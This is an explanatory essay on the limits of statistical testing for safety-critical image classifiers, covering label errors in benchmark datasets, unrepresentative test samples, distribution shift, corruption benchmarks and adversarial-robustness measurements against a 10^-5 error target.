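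Even careful labels may contain many mistakes. At an earlier stage of the same project, Kisel and colleagues had their annotators re-examine images on which they and GPT-4o had disagreed, without telling them which answer came from which source. In about half of the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. These were the most difficult images, so the rate of such changes for the whole set is much lower.

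### Wrong labels, several right labels and unsettled images

The audits differ on how many ImageNet labels are faulty partly because they count different things. An image's label may be wrong, it may be one of several correct labels, or people may be unable to agree on a correct label. The table separates these three cases. The columns overlap for Volkov and colleagues because an image whose original label is wrong can also have several correct labels.

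| Test set and audit | Original label wrong | Several right labels | No settled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Northcutt and colleagues | 0.13% | – | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Northcutt and colleagues | 0.22% | 0% | 0.32% |
| ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues | 3.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet, Beyer and colleagues | 10.0% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| ImageNet, Volkov and colleagues | 12.1% | 33.3% | – |

A wrong label can be corrected. Volkov and colleagues found that 12.1% of images were mislabeled, made up of 8.3% of all images that show a different ImageNet object and 3.8% that show no ImageNet object.

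When an image has several correct labels, scoring should accept any of them. But the number of such images found depends on how thoroughly annotators search. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object, then dropped that instruction because annotators were zooming in on objects a few dozen pixels wide. They found several correct labels in 33.3% of images, well above the 11.0% to 21.6% in earlier audits, and attribute the difference to the initial instruction.

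Images whose correct label is unsettled are the hardest to deal with. On CIFAR-10 they outnumber the wrong labels, probably because a 32-by-32-pixel photograph often lacks the detail needed to decide. On MNIST, *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks* (2018) points to differences between American and European handwriting, so the right answer may depend on who wrote the digit. For ImageNet, the last column in Beyer and colleagues' row counts the 3,163 images that were assigned no label. Some of these may show nothing from the list of classes. When Beyer and colleagues later asked people to judge the remaining mistakes of strong classifiers, some could not be decided, often because non-experts can't tell similar species apart.

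Vasudevan and colleagues found that 797 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images also appear in the training set, pixel for pixel, but with different labels. Both labels may be valid for many of these images, but a test that accepts only one would count the other as an error.

Label mistakes are more common among the images that classifiers get wrong. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audits ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images chosen because classifiers fail on them. Of the images that ImageNet-Hard took from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label, compared with about 12% of ImageNet as a whole. Two automated judges, working together, flagged only 17% as mislabelled. They found 40% of the wrong labels, and about a quarter of the labels they flagged were right. A developer whose classifier has few failures left can therefore expect many of them to be label mistakes, and can't yet rely on software to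 find them.

### What one wrong label in a thousand does to a test

Suppose that every image has exactly one right answer and that a share q of the labels are wrong. Let o be the measured error rate, the share of images on which the classifier and the label differ, and p the classifier's true error rate on the same images. Whenever the classifier is wrong, either it differs from the label or the label is wrong too. So p can't be greater than o + q. Similar reasoning gives a lower limit, and together they are

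|o − q| ≤ p ≤ o + q.

If q = 0.001, one label in a thousand is wrong. For a classifier that agrees with every label, o is zero and both limits equal 0.001. That classifier is wrong on one image in a thousand, because it has reproduced every wrong label. A flawless classifier differs from the label on exactly those images, so o is 0.001 and the limits place p only between zero and 0.002. No score on this test set can therefore show an error rate as low as 10^-5.

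At a label error rate of 0.1%, a test set of 300,000 images would have 300 wrong labels. A flawless classifier would disagree with all 300 and so fail a test that allows no errors.

Experts can review every disagreement between the classifier and the labels, which takes little work for 300 images, but this misses any image on which the classifier and the label make the same mistake. If one label in a thousand is wrong and the classifier repeats just one in a hundred of those mistakes, the review misses errors at a rate of 10^-5, which is the highest rate the target allows.

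Classifiers appear to repeat wrong labels far more often than that. The record ensemble on MNIST made nine errors. Northcutt and colleagues' workers rejected 13 of the test labels, choosing another digit or neither suggestion. If the workers were right, the ensemble repeated at least four of those 13 wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation for ImageNet. EVA-02 agreed with the original label on about 43,900 images. At most 42,600 of these images can have a valid original label, which leaves about 1,400 of the 4,150 images that show some ImageNet object but carry a wrong label. EVA-02 therefore repeated at least a third of those wrong labels. If the same held for a test set with one wrong label in a thousand, the hidden error rate would be at least 3 × 10^-4.

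A likely reason is that the training labels came from the same process as the test labels, so the classifier learned the same mistakes. Multimodal models depend less on those labels, and GPT-5.4's accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points when Volkov and colleagues switched to their new labels, while EVA-02's rose by 0.05. Northcutt and colleagues found something similar in 2021 on the ImageNet images with a clear correction. The network that ranked first of 34 on the original labels fell to 29th on the corrected ones, and the last-ranked network rose to first. The method probably caused part of this reversal, because the suggested corrections came from ResNet-50, and the new top-ranked network, ResNet-18, is a smaller version of the same design.

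A developer can reduce the problem by having a separate team label the test images, with its own instructions and without seeing the classifier's answers. Mistakes that come from the images themselves, such as confusing two species that look alike, would remain.

### What better labels would cost

The usual way to improve labels is to ask several people and take the majority. If three annotators work independently and each errs 1% of the time, the majority can be wrong only when at least two of them err. The probability of that is

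3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. This is more than thirty times better than one annotator, but still thirty times worse than 10^-5. Five annotators would bring it down to 9.9 × 10^-6, which leaves almost no room for errors by the classifier. Seven would bring it down to 3.4 × 10^-7.

Labelling each of 300,000 images seven times would produce 2.1 million labels. The crowd workers in Northcutt and colleagues' study spent about five seconds on each image, and at that pace the labelling would take 2,900 hours. The study's experts, who looked up unfamiliar categories, spent 67 seconds on each image, and at that pace it would take one person about 20 years of full-time work. Labelling each image only once, at one image a second, would take that person two weeks. The developer could save about two fifths of the labour by stopping on each image as soon as four annotators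 agree.

All of this depends on annotators making their mistakes independently, which is implausible for ambiguous images. Suppose that the 1% error rate comes entirely from 2% of the images, on which each annotator picks between two labels at random. The majority is then wrong on half of those images, or 1% of the total, however many annotators there are. To keep wrong labels below 10^-5, fewer than one image in 50,000 could be ambiguous. On MNIST, the cleanest of the test sets, Northcutt and colleagues' workers failed to agree on one image in 5,000.

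Real majority votes are much less accurate than the formula predicts. Beyer and colleagues compared simple majority votes of five crowd workers with the verdict of five computer vision experts on 256 images. By the experts' standard, about one in eleven of the labels that the workers accepted was wrong, and the workers missed more than a quarter of the correct labels. Experts also disagree with one another. In Northcutt and colleagues' review, they initially gave different answers on 23% of the images and had to settle these together.

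Some images have a right answer that takes a long time to find. Vasudevan and colleagues had to decide whether a yellow car with no other markings was a taxi. They identified the city from a bridge in the background and searched for pictures of its taxis. The car matched them, so the classifier had been right to call it a taxi and the label was incomplete.

A developer could instead drop the ambiguous images, as Beyer and colleagues did with images they could not label. This makes the labels cleaner, but it also makes the test easier than real operation, where the camera will still capture ambiguous images. The measured error rate then applies only to clear images. For some safety functions, the developer could avoid this problem by using broader categories. If a car must brake for both pedestrians and cyclists, the labels need not distinguish between them when a figure is blurred.

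### The mistakes that remain, and how people compare

Label noise explains only part of the measured error on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues identified 28,685 images that have exactly one valid label and on which the old and new annotators agree. EVA-02 still misclassified 3.1% of these, or nearly 900 images.

Vasudevan and colleagues examined such mistakes by running a large network with a top-1 accuracy of 89.5% on about 20,000 validation images for which an earlier team had recorded all valid labels. The network made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five reviewed them all and decided that 298 were correct, unclear or due to a faulty label, which left 378. This lowered the network's measured error rate from 3.7% to 2.1%. However, the review could only lower the rate, because the panel looked only at apparent mistakes and would have missed any image where the network agreed with a wrong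 label.

The panel rated about 40% of the remaining mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In one, the network mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Most of the non-major mistakes were confusions between similar things, such as two breeds of large white dog. A stronger network called Greedy Soups had an error rate of 1.4% after the same kind of review, and 36% of its mistakes were major. Leaving out doubtful labels and subtle confusions therefore gives an error rate of about 0.5%, which is still about 500 times 10^-5.

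Greedy Soups also made fewer errors than the best human labeller in an earlier study. On 1,000 of these images, its error rate was 1.4% and the person's was 2.6%, a difference of 12 images. The difference came from plants and animals, where the person's error rate was 4.6% and the network's was 1.6%. On objects, the person did slightly better, with 1.0% against 1.2%, a difference of at most two images. For MNIST, *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* gives an estimated human error rate of about 0.2%, twice the rate of the best ensemble.

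These comparisons provide little evidence about whether a classifier meets a safety target, because the human error rates are 200 and 2,600 times 10^-5. A classifier can beat the best person on ImageNet and still have an error rate about 1,000 times the target. The tasks also differ from what people do in safety roles. For example, a driver doesn't have to name a dog's breed from one still photograph, and can look again if unsure.

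The kind of mistake matters as well. The procedures that Lohn credits with catching human errors were developed around the mistakes people tend to make, but more than a third of Greedy Soups's remaining mistakes were ones that people familiar with the categories would be unlikely to make. The same procedures might therefore catch a smaller share of the classifier's errors, even if its average error rate is lower. A comparison with people would support a safety case only if it used the actual task, such as noticing a pedestrian from a moving car, and counted the dangerous errors made by both people and the classifier.

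## Test images that do not represent the images met in use

A test with enough images and correct labels can still give the wrong error rate if the images differ from those the classifier will process in use. The zero-failure rule assumes that test images are drawn at random from real operation, but most public test sets consist of photographs that people chose to put online. Several groups have measured how much error rates change when the images come from a different source, and most of the changes they found are thousands or tens of thousands of times larger than 10^-5.

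### New test sets built by the original procedure

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the procedures that had produced CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as closely as possible, then ran existing classifiers on the new images. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection from which the original dataset was drawn, and two of the researchers took the role of the original student labellers. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals, and had crowd workers check them under the original instructions.

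Every classifier was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate, and the best ImageNet classifier fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Chance could explain a difference of about one point.

The newest classifiers tended to lose the least accuracy on the new test images. They should have lost the most if the drop came from researchers spending a decade tuning their classifiers to the old images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and on ImageNet the figure was about 1.1. The ranking of the classifiers also hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they could not rule out that tuning had inflated every score by the same amount.

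Researchers built three versions of a new ImageNet test from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who picked an image as an example of its category. The version closest to the original test had an average selection frequency of 0.73, and accuracy on it was 11.8 points lower than on the original. Accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original for the version averaging 0.85, and 2.1 points higher for the version averaging 0.93. The researchers had reviewed all three versions by hand and removed wrong labels, so the choice among correctly labelled photographs alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

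Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the original 11.7-point drop to noise in the selection frequencies. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten workers per image, few enough that a doubtful photograph would sometimes get a high selection frequency by chance. Flickr's raw search results contain more doubtful photographs than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so a new image was more likely to have reached a given frequency by chance than an old image was. Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers per image and found average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this difference, only 3.6 (± 1.5) of the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

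According to the correction, classifiers did not do much worse on equivalent images. The result is still a problem for safety claims, because a careful team tried to match the difficulty of the images and missed by enough to shift accuracy by eight points. A developer who needs to know an error rate to within 10^-5 would have to match difficulty far more closely.

The effect may also grow, in relative terms, as errors become rarer. Recht and colleagues found that accuracies on the old and new test sets follow a straight line when each is converted to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For the seven CIFAR-10 classifiers listed in their main comparison, the new position is always about 0.45 standard deviations below the old one. That shift multiplies an error rate of 1.6% by 2.8, and would multiply an error rate of 10^-5 by about seven. The pattern may not continue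 that far, since no classifier in the experiment had an error rate anywhere near 10^-5.

### Unusual views, new hospitals and later years

Web photographs of chairs tend to show them upright, in a room, from the front. To avoid this kind of bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, asked nearly 6,000 crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. An app assigned each photograph one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 object rotations. The test set has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. On the shared categories, classifiers trained on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

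Two critiques, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), argue that the test doesn't separate recognising an object from finding it in a scene. Classifiers trained on single objects had to label photographs of whole rooms, so part of the drop may come from the other things in view. Barbu and colleagues describe most of the objects as centred and barely covered, which limits how much of the drop clutter can explain. The distinction matters less for a safety function, whose camera also sees whole scenes. A stronger reservation is that ObjectNet isn't a sample of real homes. Its chairs lie upside down about as often as they stand upright, so the drop shows a weakness but doesn't measure how often it would cause an error in use.

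WILDS, a collection of ten data sets, is closer to real operation because it tests changes that users of such systems face. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained networks to find tumours in tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. They also trained networks to recognise land use in satellite pictures taken before 2013, tested them on pictures from 2016 onwards, and scored them on the region of the world where they did worst. For a third data set, networks had to identify which genetic treatment a group of cells had received, using cells from new laboratory batches. The table gives these accuracies, and those of Recht and colleagues, as error rates.

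| Task | What changed | Error rate without the change | Error rate with it | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best classifier | Newly collected images | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| ImageNet, best classifier, top-5 | Newly collected images | 4% | 10% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, best classifier, top-1 | Newly collected images | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| Tumours in tissue | New hospital | 6.8% | 29.7% | 4.4 |
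| Land use from satellites | Later years, worst region | 51.4% | 67.7% | 1.3 |
| Treated cells | New laboratory batches | 60.2% | 70.1% | 1.2 |

The networks in the last two rows did worse because they had not seen images from the later years or the new batches in training, not because those images were harder. Koh and colleagues also trained networks on a mixture that included such images, and these networks did better on the same kind of test images. Three training methods designed to cope with such changes did not help on any of the three WILDS tasks in the table. On images from the new hospital, their accuracies were between 59.5% and 68.4%, against 70.3% for ordinary training.

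These figures probably overstate the typical effect, since Koh and colleagues picked data sets on which accuracy fell substantially. They left out BDD100K, a collection of driving videos, because object recognition on it was not appreciably worse when the location changed. A new location can therefore quadruple the error rate or barely change it, and a developer has to test there to find out which.

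Newer networks do better on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* reports a gain of 13 points for its network over the predecessor, DINOv2, which must therefore have mislabelled at least 13% of the images. The gain can't be subtracted from the drop of 40 to 45 points that Barbu and colleagues measured, because they tested older classifiers. On the 10,000 new ImageNet images, now called ImageNet-V2, DINOv3 is level with two other leading networks, SigLIP 2 and PE, although it trails them by 0.7 to 0.9 points on the original validation images. Their lead on the original images is 700 to 900 times 10^-5, yet it disappeared on the new ones.

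Smaller networks still make many errors on ImageNet-V2. *LAGO* (2026) describes a method that uses a small version of the CLIP network, without further training, to match regions of a picture to written descriptions of the categories. The method labelled 65.5% of the images correctly, compared with 61.7% and 49.0% for two competing systems at their best settings. Larger networks trained on ImageNet's own labels do better, so these scores do not show the highest accuracy possible.

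### Image sets as quota samples

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that test images are the wrong kind of sample, whichever classifier is tested. They say developers build an image set by listing categories, deciding how many pictures each should have, and filling the places from search engines or with a camera. Statisticians call this quota sampling. Developers control the proportions between categories, but they don't draw the images within each category at random. A search engine ranks some pictures above others, people upload the photographs they like, and a picture that isn't online has no chance of being selected.

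Experience with opinion surveys suggests that unrepresentative samples can cause large errors. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a non-random survey of 250,000 people that was about as accurate as a random sample of ten. Controlling for more characteristics helps only with those characteristics. A curator can balance the weather and the time of day and still have pictures that differ from real use in camera height, lens dirt or something nobody thought to record.

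They express the problem in a formula for the average squared difference between a classifier's accuracy on the test images and its true accuracy:

mean squared error = E[ρ²] × (N − 1)/n × (1 − n/N) × σ².

Here N is the number of images the system could meet, and n is the number in the test set. The variance σ² measures how much correctness varies from image to image, and equals p(1 − p) for a classifier with error rate p. ρ is the correlation, over all N images, between whether an image is in the test set and whether the classifier labels it correctly, and E[ρ²] is the average of its square. For a random sample, E[ρ²] is 1/(N − 1), so the formula reduces to roughly σ²/n and the error shrinks as the test grows. If selection favours easy images, ρ is larger and the error no longer shrinks in this way.

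Goldman and Tsotsos then suppose that ρ² is about 0.01 (a correlation of 0.1), that σ² is 1/4, and that the test set contains half of all possible images. The mean squared error is then 0.01 × 1 × 1/4 = 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05, or 5%. They conclude that a tester who wants to be within 5% of the true accuracy must sample at least half of all possible images, which is 5 × 10^19 images if there are 10^20.

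### Why the answer is not half of all images

The conclusion depends on the correlation staying at 0.1 however small the test set is compared with N. With 300,000 test images out of 10^20, the formula would give a typical error of about 900,000, but an estimate of accuracy can't be wrong by more than 1, so a correlation of 0.1 is impossible at that size. Goldman and Tsotsos themselves quote a limit that rules it out, which is that the average of ρ² can't exceed n/(N − n) when the test set is smaller than half the total. Here, that keeps a typical ρ below about 5.5 × 10^-8.

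A fixed selection bias behaves differently. Suppose the way of collecting images makes the test accuracy too high by an amount Δ, and ignore random variation. The correlation is then

ρ = (Δ/σ) × √(n/(N − n)).

If N becomes a hundred times larger while the collection method stays the same, ρ becomes about ten times smaller. Substituting this ρ into the formula cancels n and N, leaving a mean squared error of Δ². Extra images remove the random part of the error but do not change Δ, so a collection method that overstates a classifier's accuracy by five percentage points will do so with 10,000 images or with ten million.

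Testing therefore doesn't require half of all images, and a small test with little selection bias can be adequate. The warning that larger image sets won't cure selection bias still holds. Goldman and Tsotsos make that point separately, observing that their upper limit on the error doesn't depend on n.

Their choice of 1/4 for the variance, σ², also needs changing for a very accurate classifier. It is the largest possible value and a sensible default when the accuracy is unknown, but it describes a classifier that is wrong half the time. At an error rate of 10^-5 the variance is about 10^-5, which is 25,000 times smaller. A figure such as "within 5%" then means little, because measured rates can't go below zero and so a test can't understate an error rate of 10^-5 by more than 10^-5. An understatement smaller than that can still make the classifier look many times safer than it is.

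### How a hundredfold understatement passes the test

Suppose one in 1,000 images from a car's camera shows a pedestrian against low sun, and the classifier mislabels 10% of these images and no others. Its error rate in use is 0.001 × 0.1 = 10^-4, ten times the 10^-5 target. A random sample of 300,000 images would contain about 300 of these images and produce about 30 errors, so the classifier would almost certainly fail a zero-failure test.

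Now suppose that people seldom keep photographs taken into the sun, so the test set contains only a hundredth of the proper share of them, or about three in 300,000 images. The error rate on images collected this way is 10^-6, so the expected number of errors in the test is 0.3, and the chance of no errors is e^-0.3, or 74%. About three times out of four, the developer would claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 10^-5, when the true rate in use is ten times that limit.

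A larger test of the same kind would be more misleading. With 30 million images, the developer would see about 30 errors and calculate a narrow confidence interval close to 10^-6, but the true error rate in use would lie far outside it.

A developer could allow for under-sampling by setting a stricter target. If no kind of image is under-represented by more than a factor k, the error rate in use is at most k times the rate on images collected in the same way as the test set. To claim 10^-5, the developer would then have to show an error rate of 10^-5/k in testing. For k = 100, this would take about 30 million test images with no errors. Justifying k is difficult because it requires knowing how often each kind of image occurs in use. Weighting the test results by expected use requires the same knowledge. No value of k is large enough if some kinds of image never enter the test set.

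### When a near-random sample is possible

Goldman and Tsotsos make an exception for places where the system's inputs can be collected as they arise, such as every X-ray taken in one hospital over a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, last year's collection can serve as a random sample of next year's images, and the usual statistical methods apply. The training images may come from anywhere, since only the test images have to be representative.

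The claim then covers only that hospital. Extending it to a neighbouring hospital assumes that the two produce similar images. That assumption calls for caution, because the error rate on the tissue images in WILDS rose from 6.8% to 29.7% in a new hospital. A new X-ray machine or a change in the patients could also invalidate the claim in the original hospital.

The number of images one hospital can collect is a further limit. To collect 300,000 X-rays in a year, a hospital would have to take about 820 a day, and several X-rays of the same patient would not count as independent. A hospital with 50,000 suitable images and no errors could claim an error rate of at most 6 × 10^-5 for its own patients. Pooling images from several hospitals would give a larger sample, but each would have to supply images in proportion to its share of future use.

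A tester could also find out how biased the usual test sets are by running one classifier on them and on a random sample, then comparing the results. Goldman and Tsotsos recommend this experiment for future work. They warn against assuming that the bias found in one field holds in another, because search engines, category definitions and cameras all affect it.

### Examining how a classifier decides

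Methods from other branches of engineering don't solve the sampling problem. Manufacturers who run a batch of products until they fail also assume that the batch is a random sample. They can speed up failures with heat or heavy loads if they understand what makes the product fail, but nobody has a comparable understanding of image networks. Software testers measure how much of a program their tests have exercised, and some researchers similarly count the active units in a neural network. As Goldman and Tsotsos point out, a test set may score well on such a count simply because it shares the biases of the training images.

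They therefore want evaluation to prioritise how a model reaches its answers. In their view, a network earns some trust if it identifies a banana by its yellow colour and curved shape, but not if it identifies a ship by the water around it. They would keep a model out of safety-critical use until people can understand why it makes a given decision.

This proposal does not yield an error rate. Someone who learns that a network relies on water to identify ships can predict that it will fail on a ship in dry dock, but can't say how often it will fail without knowing how often dry docks appear. Two networks could also rely on the right features, for equally sensible reasons, yet one might miss those features in fog once in 1,000 images and the other once in a million. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that people will disagree about which reasons are sensible. Checking that a network uses the same reasons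 on all its inputs would again require a sample of those inputs.

Examining which features a network relies on can help developers find what a test set lacks. If they learn that a network relies on water to recognize ships, they can collect pictures of ships on land. Failures on these pictures would show a defect that ordinary photographs might never reveal. To support a claim of a 10^-5 error rate, developers would still need to know how often such pictures occur in use.

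## Degraded images and worst-case perturbations

New photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once, so a drop in accuracy on them is hard to trace to a cause. Testers can avoid this problem by altering labeled images in a controlled way. Some alterations are corruptions, which are non-malicious degradations such as blur, fog or sensor noise. Others are adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to cause a wrong label. Researchers average a classifier's errors over many corruptions, but in adversarial tests they count an image as a failure if they can find even one perturbation that causes a wrong label.

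### How ImageNet-C measures corruption

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption test, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to apply 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (including snow, frost and fog) and digital effects (including pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five levels of severity, so there are 75 altered versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million images in total. These images are far from independent, since they show only 50,000 different scenes.

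To score a classifier on one type of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up its top-1 error rates at the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, the 2012 network:

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these 15 ratios, written as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. The table gives some of the first results, for networks trained only on clean images.

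| Network | Error rate on clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 |

ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Its error rate was 57% of AlexNet's under brightness changes and 89% under frosted-glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich also compared how much corruption raised each network's error rate, and by that measure the newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet. Their lower error rates on corrupted images came from recognising objects better in general.

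An mCE implies a minimum average error rate, although it is not itself an error rate. If AlexNet's error rate was at least 43.5% on every type of corruption, ResNet-50's average error rate on corrupted images was at least 33%. Under the same assumption, a classifier with an error rate of 10^-5 on every type would have an mCE of about 0.002 or less.

Classifiers have improved greatly since 2019, though scores from different papers are not always comparable. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have produced the corrupted images in slightly different ways. A classifier's error rate on clean images still gives a rough minimum for its error rate on corrupted ones, because blur or snow rarely makes an object easier to recognise. EVA-02, the best ImageNet classifier in Volkov and colleagues' comparison, mislabels 3.1% of clean images with undisputed labels. Its error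 rate on corrupted images is therefore probably thousands of times 10^-5.

### How accuracy falls as images get worse

Lohn studied how quickly accuracy falls as degradation increases. He took 1,000 random ImageNet images and altered them in ten ways, at ten strengths each. The alterations were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch covering part of the picture, and many small patches with about the same total area. At the strongest settings, the large patch was 150 pixels on a side and darkening lowered brightness by 220 levels out of 255. He then ran five networks on the images without retraining them, which produced 500,000 labels.

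In most cases accuracy fell gradually, but the pattern depended on the type of degradation. Under Gaussian blur, accuracy fell at a roughly steady rate and then levelled off well above random guessing. With one large patch, it fell slowly at first and then faster, partly because the covered area grows with the square of the patch's side. All five networks lost more accuracy to many small patches than to one large patch of the same total area, which suggests that falling snow could be a problem for them.

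The shape of the curve also differed by network. The two VGG networks were fairly stable under darkening and brightening, while InceptionV3 and Xception were fairly stable under noise. InceptionV3 did poorly under brightness changes, but Xception, which has a related design, behaved more like ResNet-50. A developer therefore can't assume that one network's curve holds for another.

Lohn concludes that AI is "not so brittle" because his networks got worse gradually, whereas a brittle component works well within some limits and breaks soon after leaving them. That is a fair description of changes measured in percentage points, but a gradual decline can still be disastrous for a system that has to meet a safety target. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 10^-5 in clear weather and 10^-3 in light rain. Its error rate has risen a hundredfold, but a curve like Lohn's would look flat, because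 1,000 rainy images would contain only one error on average. None of his five networks started near 10^-5, so the experiment can't show how such a low error rate would respond to degradation.

He suggests a separate kind of safety level for unfamiliar conditions. A certifier would sort conditions by how far they depart from the training images, estimate how often each occurs, and set an acceptable failure rate for each. If condition i makes up a share wᵢ of the images in use, and the classifier's error rate under it is eᵢ, the overall error rate is

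p = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃ + …

Suppose a car drives for 400 hours a year and spends one of them in snow. To keep the overall error rate p at 10^-5, its classifier would need an error rate of at most 0.4% in snow, even if it made no errors in the other 399 hours. This calculation depends on how often each condition occurs on the road, which ImageNet-C doesn't measure because it weights every corruption and severity equally.

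### People and networks on the same degraded images

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people, whom Lohn did not test, with three networks on twelve kinds of image degradation. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 everyday categories such as dog, car or chair. The short display was meant to limit the brain's feedback processing, which the networks lack. The experiments took 82,880 trials, with five or six participants for most kinds of degradation.

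People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were more accurate on all the other degradations, slightly so for low contrast and by a larger margin for blur, rotation and noise. The networks' errors were also less varied. As the images got worse, people still spread their answers over the 16 categories, but ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy image "bottle". If a car's classifier similarly labelled noisy camera images "empty road", a sensor fault would cause a long run of identical dangerous errors.

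Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks directly on degraded images. These networks did better than people on the exact type of degradation they were trained on, but not on other types. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored no better than chance on images with uniform noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Training on fog and snow may therefore make a classifier more accurate in fog and snow without protecting it from a degradation its developers did not anticipate. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions, so that the test measures performance on unfamiliar ones.

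The networks in this comparison date from 2018 or earlier, so the size of the human advantage may have changed. The images were also shown for only 200 milliseconds, so the results understate how well people can do in practice.

### The worst change within a small limit

An adversarial test begins with a precise limit on how much an image may change. The usual limit, which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, also use, applies to each pixel value separately. If δ is the list of changes to all the values in an image, the permitted set is

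S = {δ : |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every value i}.

The usual ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. At 8/255, each value may move up or down by at most eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so counting whole steps only, it has up to 17^3072 permitted versions, or about 10^3780. A classifier is robust on the image only if it labels every version correctly.

No one can check that many versions, so testers use automated searches to look for one that causes an error. The standard suite, AutoAttack, combines four search methods. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which none of the four methods finds a change that causes an error. Because the searches can miss such changes, robust accuracy may be higher than the true worst-case accuracy, but never lower. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack,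 therefore also accepts results from searches tailored to a particular classifier.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 186 robust classifiers from the leaderboard, the newest from 2024. The table shows the most robust classifier on each test set. The last column shows how many powers of ten separate its worst-case error rate from 10^-5.

| Test set and limit | Accuracy on clean images | Robust accuracy | Worst-case error rate | Powers of ten above 10^-5 |
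|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 4.4 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 37.9% | 4.6 |

Robust accuracy on ImageNet has risen quickly. *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) claimed a record of 38.6%. Small networks trained by methods that use less compute are still well behind the best models. On CIFAR-10, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.5% robust accuracy for one such network, slightly above the best earlier result for fast training.

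These percentages depend heavily on ε. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 47% at 8/255 to 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. Nothing about using a classifier in a car or hospital makes 8/255 the right limit, so a worst-case error rate is meaningful only when its ε is stated.

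The samples are also small, because attacking an image takes much longer than classifying it. *EasyRobust* (2025) uses 5,000 attacked ImageNet images, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measures robust accuracy on 1,000. By the zero-failure rule, a perfect score would support only an upper bound on the worst-case error rate of 6 × 10^-4 with the first sample and 3 × 10^-3 with the second.

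### Why robust accuracy may stop near 90%

Most robust classifiers come from adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images and teach the network the correct labels for the attacked versions. Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this method could go on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million adjustable settings on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, then fitted a curve for the networks' loss, a measure of how badly their predictions miss. For perfectly realistic training images, the curve is

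L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of settings, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E remains. When converted to accuracy, the curve levels off near 90%. Their best network reached 74%, and they estimate that getting to human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

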